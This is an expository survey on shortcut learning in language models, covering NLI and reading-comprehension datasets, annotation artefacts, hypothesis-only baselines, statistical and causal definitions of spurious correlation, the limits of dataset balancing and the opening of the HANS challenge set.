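# Shortcut learning and spurious correlations in language models: adversarial tests of reading comprehension and ensemble-based debiasing

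## Tasks, scores and terms

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model does well on a test by using a pattern that happens to predict the right answers in one dataset but not in others. Researchers have found it in image recognition, medical diagnosis and language. In language models, they have studied it mainly on the tasks of answering questions about a short passage and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

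Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The label is "entailment" if it does, "contradiction" if the premise contradicts it, and "neutral" otherwise. For example, the premise "A woman is selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock" contradicts the hypothesis "Nobody is selling anything". A careful reader finds the label by comparing the two sentences, but on some datasets the comparison is unnecessary. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) counted how often each word in the hypotheses of a widely used NLI dataset appeared with each label. "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always with the label "contradiction". A system that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees that word labels all 52 cases correctly without reading the premises.

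### Natural language inference: SNLI and MNLI

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which contains 570,152 sentence pairs, roughly a hundred times as many as any comparable earlier collection. The premises are photo captions. For each one, a paid online worker who could not see the photo wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. The instructions gave the example "Two dogs are running through a field", for which a worker could write "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction).

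Each caption received one hypothesis of each kind, so the three labels are almost equally common. NLI is scored by accuracy, the percentage of pairs labeled correctly, and a system that always gives the same answer scores about 34%.

Bowman and colleagues also checked the labels on about a tenth of the pairs by having four more workers label each pair without knowing the original label. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed for 58%. This is good evidence that the labels are correct, but it doesn't show whether someone could guess them from the hypothesis alone, because the checkers always saw both sentences.

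Photo captions cover a narrow range of subjects, so Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced a broader dataset, MultiNLI or MNLI, in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. It has about 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres, including fiction, telephone conversations, travel guides and government documents. The collection method was much the same, with workers reading a premise and writing one hypothesis for each label. In one pair from the telephone genre, the speaker recalls that "someone else noticed it", the hypothesis begins "No one noticed", and the label is contradiction.

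### Reading comprehension: SQuAD and the F1 score

The standard question-answering dataset of the period was the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) split 536 Wikipedia articles into paragraphs and asked workers to write up to five questions about each paragraph and highlight the answers in the text. To discourage questions that repeated the paragraph's wording, the interface displayed a reminder to use their own words and disabled copy and paste. The dataset has 107,785 questions, and each answer is a span, an unbroken run of words in the paragraph. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation "falls under gravity", so the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

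In extractive reading comprehension, the system answers a question by picking the word in the passage where the answer starts and the word where it ends, instead of writing its own.

Spans are easy to mark, but people disagree about where they should begin and end. Rajpurkar and colleagues give the example of "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". An exact-match score would count one of these as wrong, so SQuAD also uses the F1 score, which gives credit for overlapping words. Suppose the reference answer is the longer span and a system predicts the shorter one. The calculation ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", which leaves four words in the reference and two in the prediction.

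- Precision is the share of predicted words that appear in the reference: 2/2 = 1.
- Recall is the share of reference words that appear in the prediction: 2/4 = 0.5.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67, or 67 on the usual scale from 0 to 100.

Each question in the development and test sets has at least three reference answers from different workers. The system's score on a question is its highest F1 against any of them, so if one worker had marked just "monsoon trough", the prediction above would score 100. The score for a test set is the average over its questions. A system can therefore average 75 by getting three quarters of the questions exactly right and picking entirely the wrong words on the rest, or by being slightly off on nearly all of them.

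People also score below 100. Rajpurkar and colleagues treated one worker's answers as predictions and scored them against the other workers' answers. On the test set, this gave an F1 of 86.8 and an exact match on 77.0% of questions. Most mismatches occurred because a worker included or left out an inessential phrase.

### Training and fine-tuning

A model learns either task by supervised training. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Given an input, such as a premise and a hypothesis, it produces a probability for every possible label. A loss measures how poorly these probabilities match the correct label. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, which is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. An algorithm changes the parameters slightly to lower the average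 loss, and repeats this over the whole training set, often several times.

The loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the correct label. If the correct label is "contradiction" and the model assigns it a probability of 0.99, the loss is the same whether the model compared the two sentences or reacted to the word "nobody".

From 2018 onwards, most models for these tasks were not trained from scratch. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) presented a model from Google that learns in two steps. The first step, pre-training, needs no human labels. Devlin and colleagues took 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, selected 15% of the word pieces at random, hid most of them, and trained the model to predict the originals from the text on both sides. The model also learned to tell whether one stretch of text followed another in the original document. The second step,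 fine-tuning, adds a small output layer for the new task and trains the whole model on labelled examples, starting from the pre-trained parameters.

The same pre-trained model can serve both tasks. For NLI, the model takes the premise and hypothesis as one sequence, and the output layer turns a single summary vector into three probabilities, one per label. For SQuAD, it takes the question and paragraph together, and the output layer gives each word in the paragraph one probability of being the start of the answer and another of being the end. Fine-tuning is fast, and took about half an hour for a BERT model for SQuAD on one of Google's specialised processors. The results were also very good for the time. BERT reached 86.7% accuracy on MNLI and an F1 of 93.2 on a revised release of SQuAD, above the human score that Rajpurkar and colleagues had recorded.

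Much larger models are now usually given such tests through an instruction in the prompt, without fine-tuning. MNLI is still used with these models. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large language models on it and found accuracies between 67% and 89% on the unaltered pairs.

### What a held-out test can detect

A model with enough parameters can memorise its training examples, so a high score on them proves little. Researchers usually hold some of the data out of training and test on that. Both Stanford datasets are split so that a model cannot succeed by remembering a caption or a paragraph from training. Bowman and colleagues put every pair that uses a given caption into the same part of SNLI. Rajpurkar and colleagues divided SQuAD by article, with 80% of the articles for training, 10% for development and 10% for the final test.

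A model can still succeed by a shortcut though the training and test sets share no captions, because the same pool of workers, following the same instructions, wrote the hypotheses for both. If their contradictions often contain "nobody" in the training set, they will often contain it in the test set.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with a toy experiment. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features could therefore separate the two: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and position. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than random guessing when the objects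 appeared in other positions. It had learned to use position, although a person would have used shape.

The good score on the first set of new pictures could not have revealed this, and neither could a larger test set of the same kind. If two decision rules give different answers on a share *d* of the inputs from some source, their expected accuracies on test examples from that source differ by at most *d*. For the shape rule and the position rule, *d* is zero as long as the pictures keep the original arrangement, so their accuracies are equal. With real text *d* is seldom exactly zero, since some contradictions contain no telltale word and some telltale words appear under other labels, but a rule that is right most of the time for the wrong reason can still account for a large part of the score.

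Researchers therefore distinguish between two kinds of test. An in-distribution test uses data from the same source as the training data, collected and sampled in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues use the statistical abbreviation i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed"). An out-of-distribution test uses data that differ systematically from the training data, like the pictures with the objects moved.

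"Out-of-distribution" is a relative term, however, and such a test exposes a shortcut only if it changes the pattern the shortcut depends on. Varying the size of the stars and moons would defeat a rule that counts pixels but not the position rule. MNLI, for example, takes its training pairs from only five of its ten genres. Its test data have a "matched" part from those five genres and a "mismatched" part from the other five. The strongest model that Williams and colleagues trained on MNLI scored 72.3% on the matched part and 72.1% on the mismatched part, so what it had learned carried over to unfamiliar genres. But workers wrote the hypotheses for all ten genres in much the same way, so a rule based on their habits of phrasing could carry over just as well.

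### Artefact, shortcut, bias and challenge set

An artefact is a pattern in a dataset, left by the way people collected the data, that predicts the label without the reasoning the task was designed to test. The term comes from Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018). In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, they list "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" as strong signs of contradiction. They also point out that artefacts do not make any single example incorrect. Each of the 52 pairs with "Nobody" may be a valid contradiction, and the problem is that the dataset has no entailments with the same word.

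A shortcut is a decision rule used by a model that works on a dataset's own test set but fails where the dataset's accidental patterns are absent. An artefact makes a shortcut possible, but a particular model may not take it. For example, finding "nobody" in 52 contradictions does not prove that any model relies on the word.

Gururangan and colleagues wrote of models exploiting "shortcuts in the data". Geirhos and colleagues later introduced the general term "shortcut learning" and argued that many seemingly unrelated failures were cases of the same thing. One of their examples is a system that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than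 at others.

Researchers still use older and competing names for shortcut learning. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, found separate lines of research on the same problem under several of these names. The most common is "spurious correlation", which roughly means a link between a feature of the input and the label that a competent solver should not rely on. The exact definition is disputed. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, require the feature to be "non-predictive" of the label, but Steinmann and colleagues reject this condition.

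Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, use "bias" to mean a superficial pattern that predicts the answers in a dataset, such as the tendency of SQuAD answers to appear near words from the question. The word does not mean prejudice here. Clark and colleagues distinguish their problem from research on fairness, which often tries to remove information about gender or ethnicity from a model altogether. A model cannot ignore the words of a question in the same way, because it needs them to find the answer.

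A challenge set is a test set in which a particular shortcut gives wrong answers. To detect a model that treats "nobody" as a sign of contradiction, one could collect pairs such as "The beach is empty" and "Nobody is sunbathing on the beach", where the label is entailment. A model that compares the sentences should do as well on these as on ordinary pairs of similar difficulty, but a model that relies on the word alone will get them all wrong.

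Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, applied adversarial testing to SQuAD by adding to its paragraphs a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't change the correct answer. Clark and colleagues (2019) tried to stop a model from relying on a known superficial pattern by training it together with a deliberately naive model that can use only that pattern.

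## How artefacts enter datasets, and which correlations are spurious

### Writing habits and instructions

A worker who writes hypotheses for SNLI needs three new sentences for every caption, and simple strategies make this easier. Gururangan and colleagues inferred several likely strategies from the words associated with each label. A worker can write an entailment by making the caption vaguer, replacing "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument", or an exact number with "some" or "at least". For a neutral hypothesis, the worker can add a plausible detail that the caption leaves open, such as an adjective ("tall", "sad") or a reason for what someone is doing. Contradictions often contain a negation or the word "sleeping", which conflicts with almost any activity in a photo. "Cat" is also associated with contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

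The methods workers use to write hypotheses also affect length. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailments have seven or fewer. In 8.8% of entailments, every word also occurs in the caption, as would happen if the worker had just deleted part of the caption. This is true of only 0.2% of the other hypotheses.

Poliak and colleagues point out that nothing in the task encouraged workers to look for less obvious contradictions. The instructions may even have suggested some of the recipes. In the instructions' example about two dogs in a field, the entailment mentioned "animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" are among the strongest signs of entailment in the finished dataset.

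Gururangan and colleagues could only suspect a causal link here. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, found better evidence of such a link in 14 other datasets, most of them for question answering. For each dataset, they identified the most common word pattern in the examples shown to workers and counted how often it occurred in what the workers wrote. In Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, about 36% of the instruction examples asked for a name ("What is the name ..."), as did 57% of the training questions and 60% of the test questions. On average, the most common pattern appeared in 73% of the instruction examples and 61% of the collected data.

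Such a match could reflect the task itself, since "How long" is a natural way to begin a question about duration. But for two of the datasets, Parmar and colleagues found that the pattern was substantially less frequent in questions collected without examples in the instructions than in those collected with them.

### Hypothesis-only classifiers

A hypothesis-only classifier estimates how much of a dataset can be labelled correctly from the cues in total, which counts of single words do not show. Researchers delete the premises from the training and test data, train a classifier on the hypotheses and labels, and compare its accuracy with the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common label. The classifier can beat this baseline only if the hypotheses carry information about the labels.

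Gururangan and colleagues tested whether a simple program could label the examples from the hypothesis alone, without the premise. They used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, against a majority baseline of 34.3%. On MNLI it reached 53.9% on the matched part and 52.3% on the mismatched part, where the baselines were 35.4% and 35.2%.

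Poliak and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, using a neural network that reads the words in order. Workers wrote the hypotheses in only two of them. In five others, people judged pairs that someone else or a program put together, and the remaining three were automatic conversions of datasets made for other tasks.

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only accuracy (%) | Majority baseline (%) |
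|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers' own sentences | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MNLI, matched | Workers' own sentences | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| MNLI, mismatched | Workers' own sentences | 55.2 | 35.2 |
| SciTail | Science questions turned into statements | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | Automatic generation | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| ADD-1 | Premise with an adjective added or removed | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| SICK | Rule-based rewriting of existing sentences | 56.9 | 56.9 |
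| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| SPR | Templates about the participants in an event | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| FN+ | Premise with one word replaced | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| DPR | Premise with a pronoun replaced by a noun | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The MNLI figures are for the development set, because the test labels were not public. The classifier beat the baseline on six of the ten datasets. The gains were about 35 points on SNLI and 20 on MNLI, and among the other datasets only SPR had a gain of that size. On the four datasets with no gain, the classifier learned to predict the most common label every time.

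Workers' habits cannot explain the gains on SPR and FN+, since no worker wrote those hypotheses. In FN+, the automatic word replacement often produced ungrammatical sentences, such as "That is the way the system creations", and these were usually not entailments. Poliak and colleagues examined 50 entailed and 50 non-entailed hypotheses that the classifier had labelled correctly, and found that 88% of the entailed ones were grammatical, compared with only 20% of the others. The cue was therefore probably bad grammar, which is a true artefact because it has nothing to do with whether one sentence follows from another.

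SPR's hypotheses, by contrast, include "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", and anyone who knows what the words mean can guess that the first is true and the second false. A high hypothesis-only score can therefore come from knowledge of the world as well as from an accident of data collection. Poliak and colleagues considered such knowledge a legitimate part of understanding language, though not what NLI is mainly supposed to test.

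A low score is also hard to interpret. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this with a deliberately artificial dataset. They copied every SNLI pair three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only classifier can do no better than chance, because every hypothesis occurs equally often with each label, but a model that sees the whole input can get everything right by reading the label from the premise. In another version, they split the answer between a code word in the premise and a code word in the hypothesis, so that a premise-only classifier would fail too.

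Feng and colleagues then looked for something similar in the real SNLI. A BERT classifier scored 70.1% when it saw only the hypothesis and 74.6% when it also saw the last noun of the premise, so with one extra word it solved about 15% of the pairs on which the hypothesis alone had failed. In one of these pairs, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying", the noun was "camera", and the correct label was contradiction. Children near a camera tend to be smiling in the training data. Feng and colleagues count this as an artefact because the noun looks useless to a human reader. That is debatable, since a person might also guess that children smile for cameras, but their general argument does not depend on this case.

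Dataset builders still report hypothesis-only results. On *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, two large chat models that saw only the hypotheses had F1 scores between 21% and 29%, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. The paper concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artefacts. But a low score from a general-purpose model that has not trained on a dataset's hypotheses is weaker evidence than one from a trained classifier, because the model has had no chance to learn which words go with which labels in that dataset. Other tests remove different parts of the input. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, for example, removes the nouns or the verbs.

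### Datasets written by language models

Researchers now often use language models to write training and test data, because they are cheaper and faster than paid workers. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the SNLI workers' instructions and a third of the SNLI training captions. They then trained BERT classifiers to predict the labels from each model's hypotheses alone, without the captions. The classifiers reached 96% accuracy on GPT-4's hypotheses, 91% on Llama's and 86% on Mistral's, compared with 72% on the human-written ones.

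The reason was that the models' hypotheses were very repetitive. For the premise "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", GPT-4 produced the contradiction "Two women are swimming in a pool", and "swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of its roughly 44,500 contradictions. Poor labelling was not the reason, since Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source by hand and agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels and 93% of SNLI's, although they agreed with somewhat fewer of Llama's and Mistral's.

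Some of the cues came directly from the prompt. The instructions' example of a neutral hypothesis begins with "Someone", which appears 4,092 times in Llama's output, almost always with the neutral label. Other cues resemble those in human-written hypotheses, including "outdoors" for entailment and "sleeping" for contradiction. A classifier trained on the human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses and 72% on new human-written ones, so some of the workers' patterns seem to appear more consistently in GPT-4's hypotheses than in the workers' own.

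*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), the fuller version of the study, reports that a simple classifier that could use just ten words scored above 60% on each model's hypotheses, while the equivalent classifier for SNLI barely beat the majority baseline. Replacing human writers with language models therefore does not remove artefacts by itself. Newer models or careful filtering might give better results, since all three models date from 2023 and the researchers did not filter the output.

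### Competency problems

Almost everyone would agree that the word "nobody" alone should not determine an NLI label. The word "amazing" in a film review is a less clear case, because most reviews that contain it really are positive, and the pattern did not come from crowdworkers or their instructions.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that this correlation is spurious too. "Amazing" can occur in a sarcastic review or after a negation, and a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single input feature gives any information about the label, so all the information is in how features combine. With two labels, for example, each should apply to half of the texts that contain "amazing". In their view, all correlations between simple features and labels are spurious in a language-understanding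 task.

Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task's purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that a system for sorting film reviews would benefit from using the word "amazing". But they object to its use in a test of whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment, because the machine could then do well without that understanding.

Real datasets depart from this ideal, and Gardner and colleagues model how that happens with rejection sampling. Suppose that there are two labels, positive and negative, and that in unbiased data half of the texts with a certain word have each label. A person draws texts from this source to build a dataset. Whenever a text contains the word and is negative, the person discards it with probability *r* and draws another. Out of every 100 texts with the word, all 50 positive ones survive, along with 50(1 − *r*) of the negative ones. The share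 of positive texts among the survivors is

*p* = 50 / (50 + 50(1 − *r*)) = 1 / (2 − *r*)

If *r* is 0, the share is 0.5. If the person discards half of the negative texts, *r* is 0.5 and the share rises to 1/1.5, or about 0.67. The share approaches 1 as *r* approaches 1, and "nobody" in SNLI is close to this extreme. Gardner and colleagues offer the model as an approximation of the result and do not suppose that workers literally write and discard sentences this way.

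The formula does not include the number of texts, so a larger dataset from the same biased process will have the same bias. Employing more workers can help if their habits differ, because their preferences then partly cancel out. It does not help with habits that all the workers share, for instance because they read the same instructions.

#### The z-test

Even unbiased data will rarely have shares of exactly one half or one third, because of chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore use a standard statistical test to decide whether a word's departure from the expected share is too large to be luck. If a word occurs *n* times, a share *p̂* of these occurrences has a given label, and *p₀* is the share expected without bias, then

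*z* = (*p̂* − *p₀*) / √(*p₀*(1 − *p₀*) / *n*)

The numerator is the size of the departure, and the denominator is how far the share would typically stray by chance. Testing many words will produce some large values of *z* by chance, so the threshold has to be strict. Gardner and colleagues divided a significance level of 0.01 by the 28,000 words in the SNLI vocabulary, which corresponds to a *z* threshold of about 5.

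If 40% of a word's occurrences have the neutral label, where a third would be expected, the departure is 0.40 − 0.333 = 0.067.

- With 1,000 occurrences, the denominator is √(0.222 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0149, and *z* ≈ 4.5. The word passes as unbiased.
- With 4,000 occurrences, the denominator is half as large, about 0.0075, and *z* ≈ 8.9. The word counts as an artefact.

With three labels, the rejection model gives a share of 0.40 when a person discards a quarter of the texts that contain the word and have either of the other labels. A fairly mild preference is enough to produce a clear artefact in a large dataset.

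The z-test flags many more words in SNLI than earlier methods did. Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by how strongly they were associated with one label, which favours words like "nobody". The z-test also flags very common words that are only slightly associated with a label. "For" and "to" have the two highest values for the neutral label, presumably because workers often wrote neutral hypotheses by adding a purpose to the premise.

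Because *z* grows with the square root of *n*, the number of artefacts the test finds depends on the size of the dataset. Gardner and colleagues found many fewer in a random sample of 24% of SNLI, even though the workers' habits were the same. A high *z* therefore shows that a correlation is real, but not that it is large or harmful. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024), a study of simple cues in benchmarks for large models, notes that the test also examines only one feature at a time. The test would therefore miss a combination like "crying" in the hypothesis with "camera" in the premise.

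Purely statistical definitions of artefacts remain in use. *UNMASK* (2026) presents a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers. It counts any feature as an artefact if a label is more or less common among texts with that feature than among all texts. It treats whether a trained model relies on the feature as a separate question.

### Correlation and causation

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied to Gardner and colleagues with a toy grammar. Every sentence in it has a subject, a linking verb that can be negated, and an adjective, as in "The pizza was delicious". The task is to judge whether the sentence is positive or negative, which depends only on the verb and the adjective.

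Suppose that the reviewers happen to like pizza and dislike sushi. Eisenstein expresses the strength of this preference as a number α. Pizza with a positive opinion and sushi with a negative one each make up (1 + α)/4 of the sentences, and the two opposite combinations each make up (1 − α)/4. If α is 0.6, 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive. The word "pizza" therefore predicts the label, even though changing it to "sushi" in a sentence does not change the sentiment. Such a correlation is unlikely to last, because it is easy to imagine another group of reviewers who prefer sushi.

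The reverse can also happen. The table below shows how common four sentences would be if the grammar negated half of all verbs, and if it negated only a tenth.

| Sentence | Sentiment | Half of verbs negated | A tenth of verbs negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pizza was delicious | Positive | 25% | 45% |
| The pizza wasn't disappointing | Positive | 25% | 5% |
| The pizza was disappointing | Negative | 25% | 45% |
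| The pizza wasn't delicious | Negative | 25% | 5% |

When half of the verbs are negated, "delicious" and "wasn't" each appear in as many negative sentences as positive ones. Neither word alone is informative about the label, and the data meet Gardner and colleagues' standard. But changing either word reverses the sentiment, so a model should not ignore a word just because it is uncorrelated with the label.

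When only a tenth of the verbs are negated, as is more realistic, 90% of the sentences with "delicious" are positive. This happens because people say food is delicious more often than they say it isn't, not because anyone is biased. Gardner and colleagues would still have to call the correlation spurious. Eisenstein concludes that almost any natural text will violate their condition, and that the violations worth removing are those where the label would stay the same if the feature changed. Identifying these cases requires knowledge that statistics alone cannot provide, such as that the choice of dish does not affect whether an opinion is favourable.

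#### Counterfactual invariance

Eisenstein took the idea of a label that stays the same from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021), which defined it for a model's predictions. Let *Z* be something that should not affect the prediction, such as a film's genre when the task is to predict a review's star rating. Let *X*(*z*) be the text the reviewer would have written if the genre had been *z* and everything else had been the same. A model *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if *f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′)) for every pair of genres *z* and *z*′. For example, replacing Adam Sandler, a comedy actor, with Hugh Grant, known for romances, should not change the predicted rating.

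Veitch and colleagues describe two ways genre and rating could become correlated without either affecting the other. One is confounding, where a common cause influences both. Fans of romantic comedies, for example, might be more generous reviewers than fans of horror, whatever they watch. The other is selection, where the choice of data creates the correlation. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, then horror will be associated with high ratings in that dataset. Gardner and colleagues' rejection model is also a form of selection.

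Ordinary datasets cannot directly show whether a model meets this definition of invariance, because nobody can observe the review that the same person would have written about a film in another genre. Veitch and colleagues derive weaker conditions that can be tested on data, but the right condition depends on the direction of cause and effect. If the writer's opinion shapes the text, an invariant model's predictions should not vary with genre among reviews with the same true rating. If the text comes first, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and confounding is the only source of the correlation, the predictions should not vary with *Z* across all reviews, regardless of their true labels. The two conditions generally conflict, and enforcing the wrong one can make a model discard useful information.

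The causal direction between text and label is not always obvious in language tasks. In SNLI, workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a label they had been given, but later checkers had to read the text to choose a label. Eisenstein considers either direction defensible for many tasks.

A correlation can be reliable without being causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night. The phase of the moon explains both, and changing the tide would not make the night brighter. The correlation is spurious in the usual scientific sense, but it is stable and could be useful for prediction. Whether a model should use it depends on the model's purpose and where people will apply the model.

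### Features that are necessary but not sufficient

Negation, the most familiar artefact in NLI, does not fit any of these definitions well, because it is a cue that workers overused but it also changes the meaning of a sentence. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, compare it with the name of a director in a film review. The review "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" would still be positive with almost any other name. But the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", and removing "not" removes the contradiction. If the word is hidden, even a person cannot tell what the label should be.

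Joshi and colleagues use two probabilities to express the difference.

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were replaced, among examples that have both the feature and the label.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, among examples that have neither.

A director's name has a low probability of both necessity and sufficiency, so it is irrelevant. "Not" has a high probability of necessity for contradiction but a low probability of sufficiency, because adding it to an arbitrary hypothesis often doesn't produce a contradiction. Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as one minus its probability of sufficiency, averaged over contexts. Both features are spurious by this measure, but a good model should ignore the name and use "not" together with the rest of the input.

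They put word overlap in the same category as negation. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", and the sentences share most of their words. Replacing "doctor" with "guard" in the hypothesis breaks the entailment, so the overlap matters. But overlap does not guarantee entailment, and the challenge set HANS contains many pairs with complete overlap and no entailment.

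This is a serious objection to training models to satisfy either of the earlier definitions. A model that was counterfactually invariant to "not" would misunderstand every negated sentence. Gardner and colleagues' condition would not normally hold, since the label does depend on the word. Joshi and colleagues admit that their definition is very strict, because context can modify the effect of nearly any feature. They also admit that estimating the probabilities usually requires people to label altered examples. For many features, though, a competent speaker can tell which category applies without an experiment, and the distinction is more useful in practice than a single list of suspicious words.

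### The limits of balancing

If artefacts are uneven label shares, adding or removing examples could even them out, but Gururangan and colleagues saw from the start that removal can create new artefacts. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word only in entailments and neutral pairs, where it becomes a sign that the label is not contradiction. Deleting the easy examples also removes valid inferences that a model should learn, such as that a dog is an animal.

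Adding edited copies of existing examples can work better, depending on how people edit them. Gardner and colleagues showed that, under strong assumptions about independence, edits remove single-word artefacts if they change the label about half the time for each word. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, human edits had changed the label a little under half the time for a typical word, and nearly all the words in the edited questions appeared with each label at rates consistent with no bias. In a set of film reviews, every edit had reversed the label, and the artefacts were about as strong as before. An edit that changes "amazing" to "terrible" and the label from positive to negative leaves both words as predictive as they were.

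Some later methods apply the z-test directly. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) describes a filter that rejects examples that contribute to high *z* values. But Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in the data, while too much removes what a model needs to learn.

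They begin with a training set of four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the set is balanced by Gardner and colleagues' standard. A model could still memorise the pairs instead of learning what the words mean. It would then get "not very good" wrong, because it has learned that "very good" is positive. Preventing this would require balancing pairs of words too, and the same argument then applies to groups of three or more.

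Balancing pairs can remove everything there is to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate this with a function of two binary inputs that outputs 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. Neither input alone predicts the output, but together they determine it. If every pair has to occur equally often with both outputs, the data contain no pattern. Similarly, if a dataset's longest text has *n* words, balancing all combinations of up to *n* words makes every text equally common with every label. There may be a useful level of balancing between the two extremes, but Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether it exists and whether any method could find it.

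They also doubt that complete balancing would be desirable. People leave much unsaid and rely on listeners to assume what is usual, such as that someone who receives a gift is pleased. This assumption is sometimes wrong, and by a strict definition the correlation behind it is spurious, but a model without it would understand less. They make an exception for social stereotypes, where there is good reason not to let a model assume what is common in the data.

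Schwartz and Stanovsky acknowledge that balancing can still improve results on new kinds of data. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer artefacts in a subset of SNLI selected by an existing filtering method than in a random subset of the same size. The benefit seems to depend on the kind of feature. Joshi and colleagues balanced MNLI so that neither word overlap nor an artificial cue, two exclamation marks at the end of the hypothesis, predicted the label. They then trained models only on examples with the feature or only on examples without it. With the exclamation marks, models performed about equally well on both groups. But models trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments, even though overlap did not predict the label in their training data. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the two groups require different knowledge. For example, to recognise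 that "He lives in the northern part of Canada" entails "He stays in a cold place", a model must know that northern Canada is cold, which it does not learn from balanced labels.

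## How trained models come to rely on artefacts

A challenge set can show whether a trained model actually uses a shortcut that its training data make available.

### HANS: three heuristics for entailment

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), the best-known challenge set for NLI. McCoy and colleagues built it to test their suspicion that models trained on MNLI use three rules of thumb, all of which predict entailment.

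| Heuristic | Predicts entailment when the hypothesis | Premise | Hypothesis wrongly labelled as entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise | The doctors visited the lawyer | The lawyer visited the doctors |
| Subsequence | is an unbroken run of words from the premise | The senator near the lawyer danced | The lawyer danced |
| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist | The actor slept |

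The subsequence and constituent heuristics are special cases of lexical overlap. All three work well on MNLI. In its training set, 2,158 pairs support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 contradict it, so it is right 89% of the time when it applies, and the other two are right about 95% of the time. The 261 exceptions are weak evidence against the heuristic, because 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those by learning a second shortcut for negation and keeping the first.

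McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each heuristic, five where the correct label is entailment and five where it is not, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose the vocabulary so that every sentence was plausible, because a model could reject an implausible hypothesis like "The book read the student" without looking at the premise. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing scores 50%.

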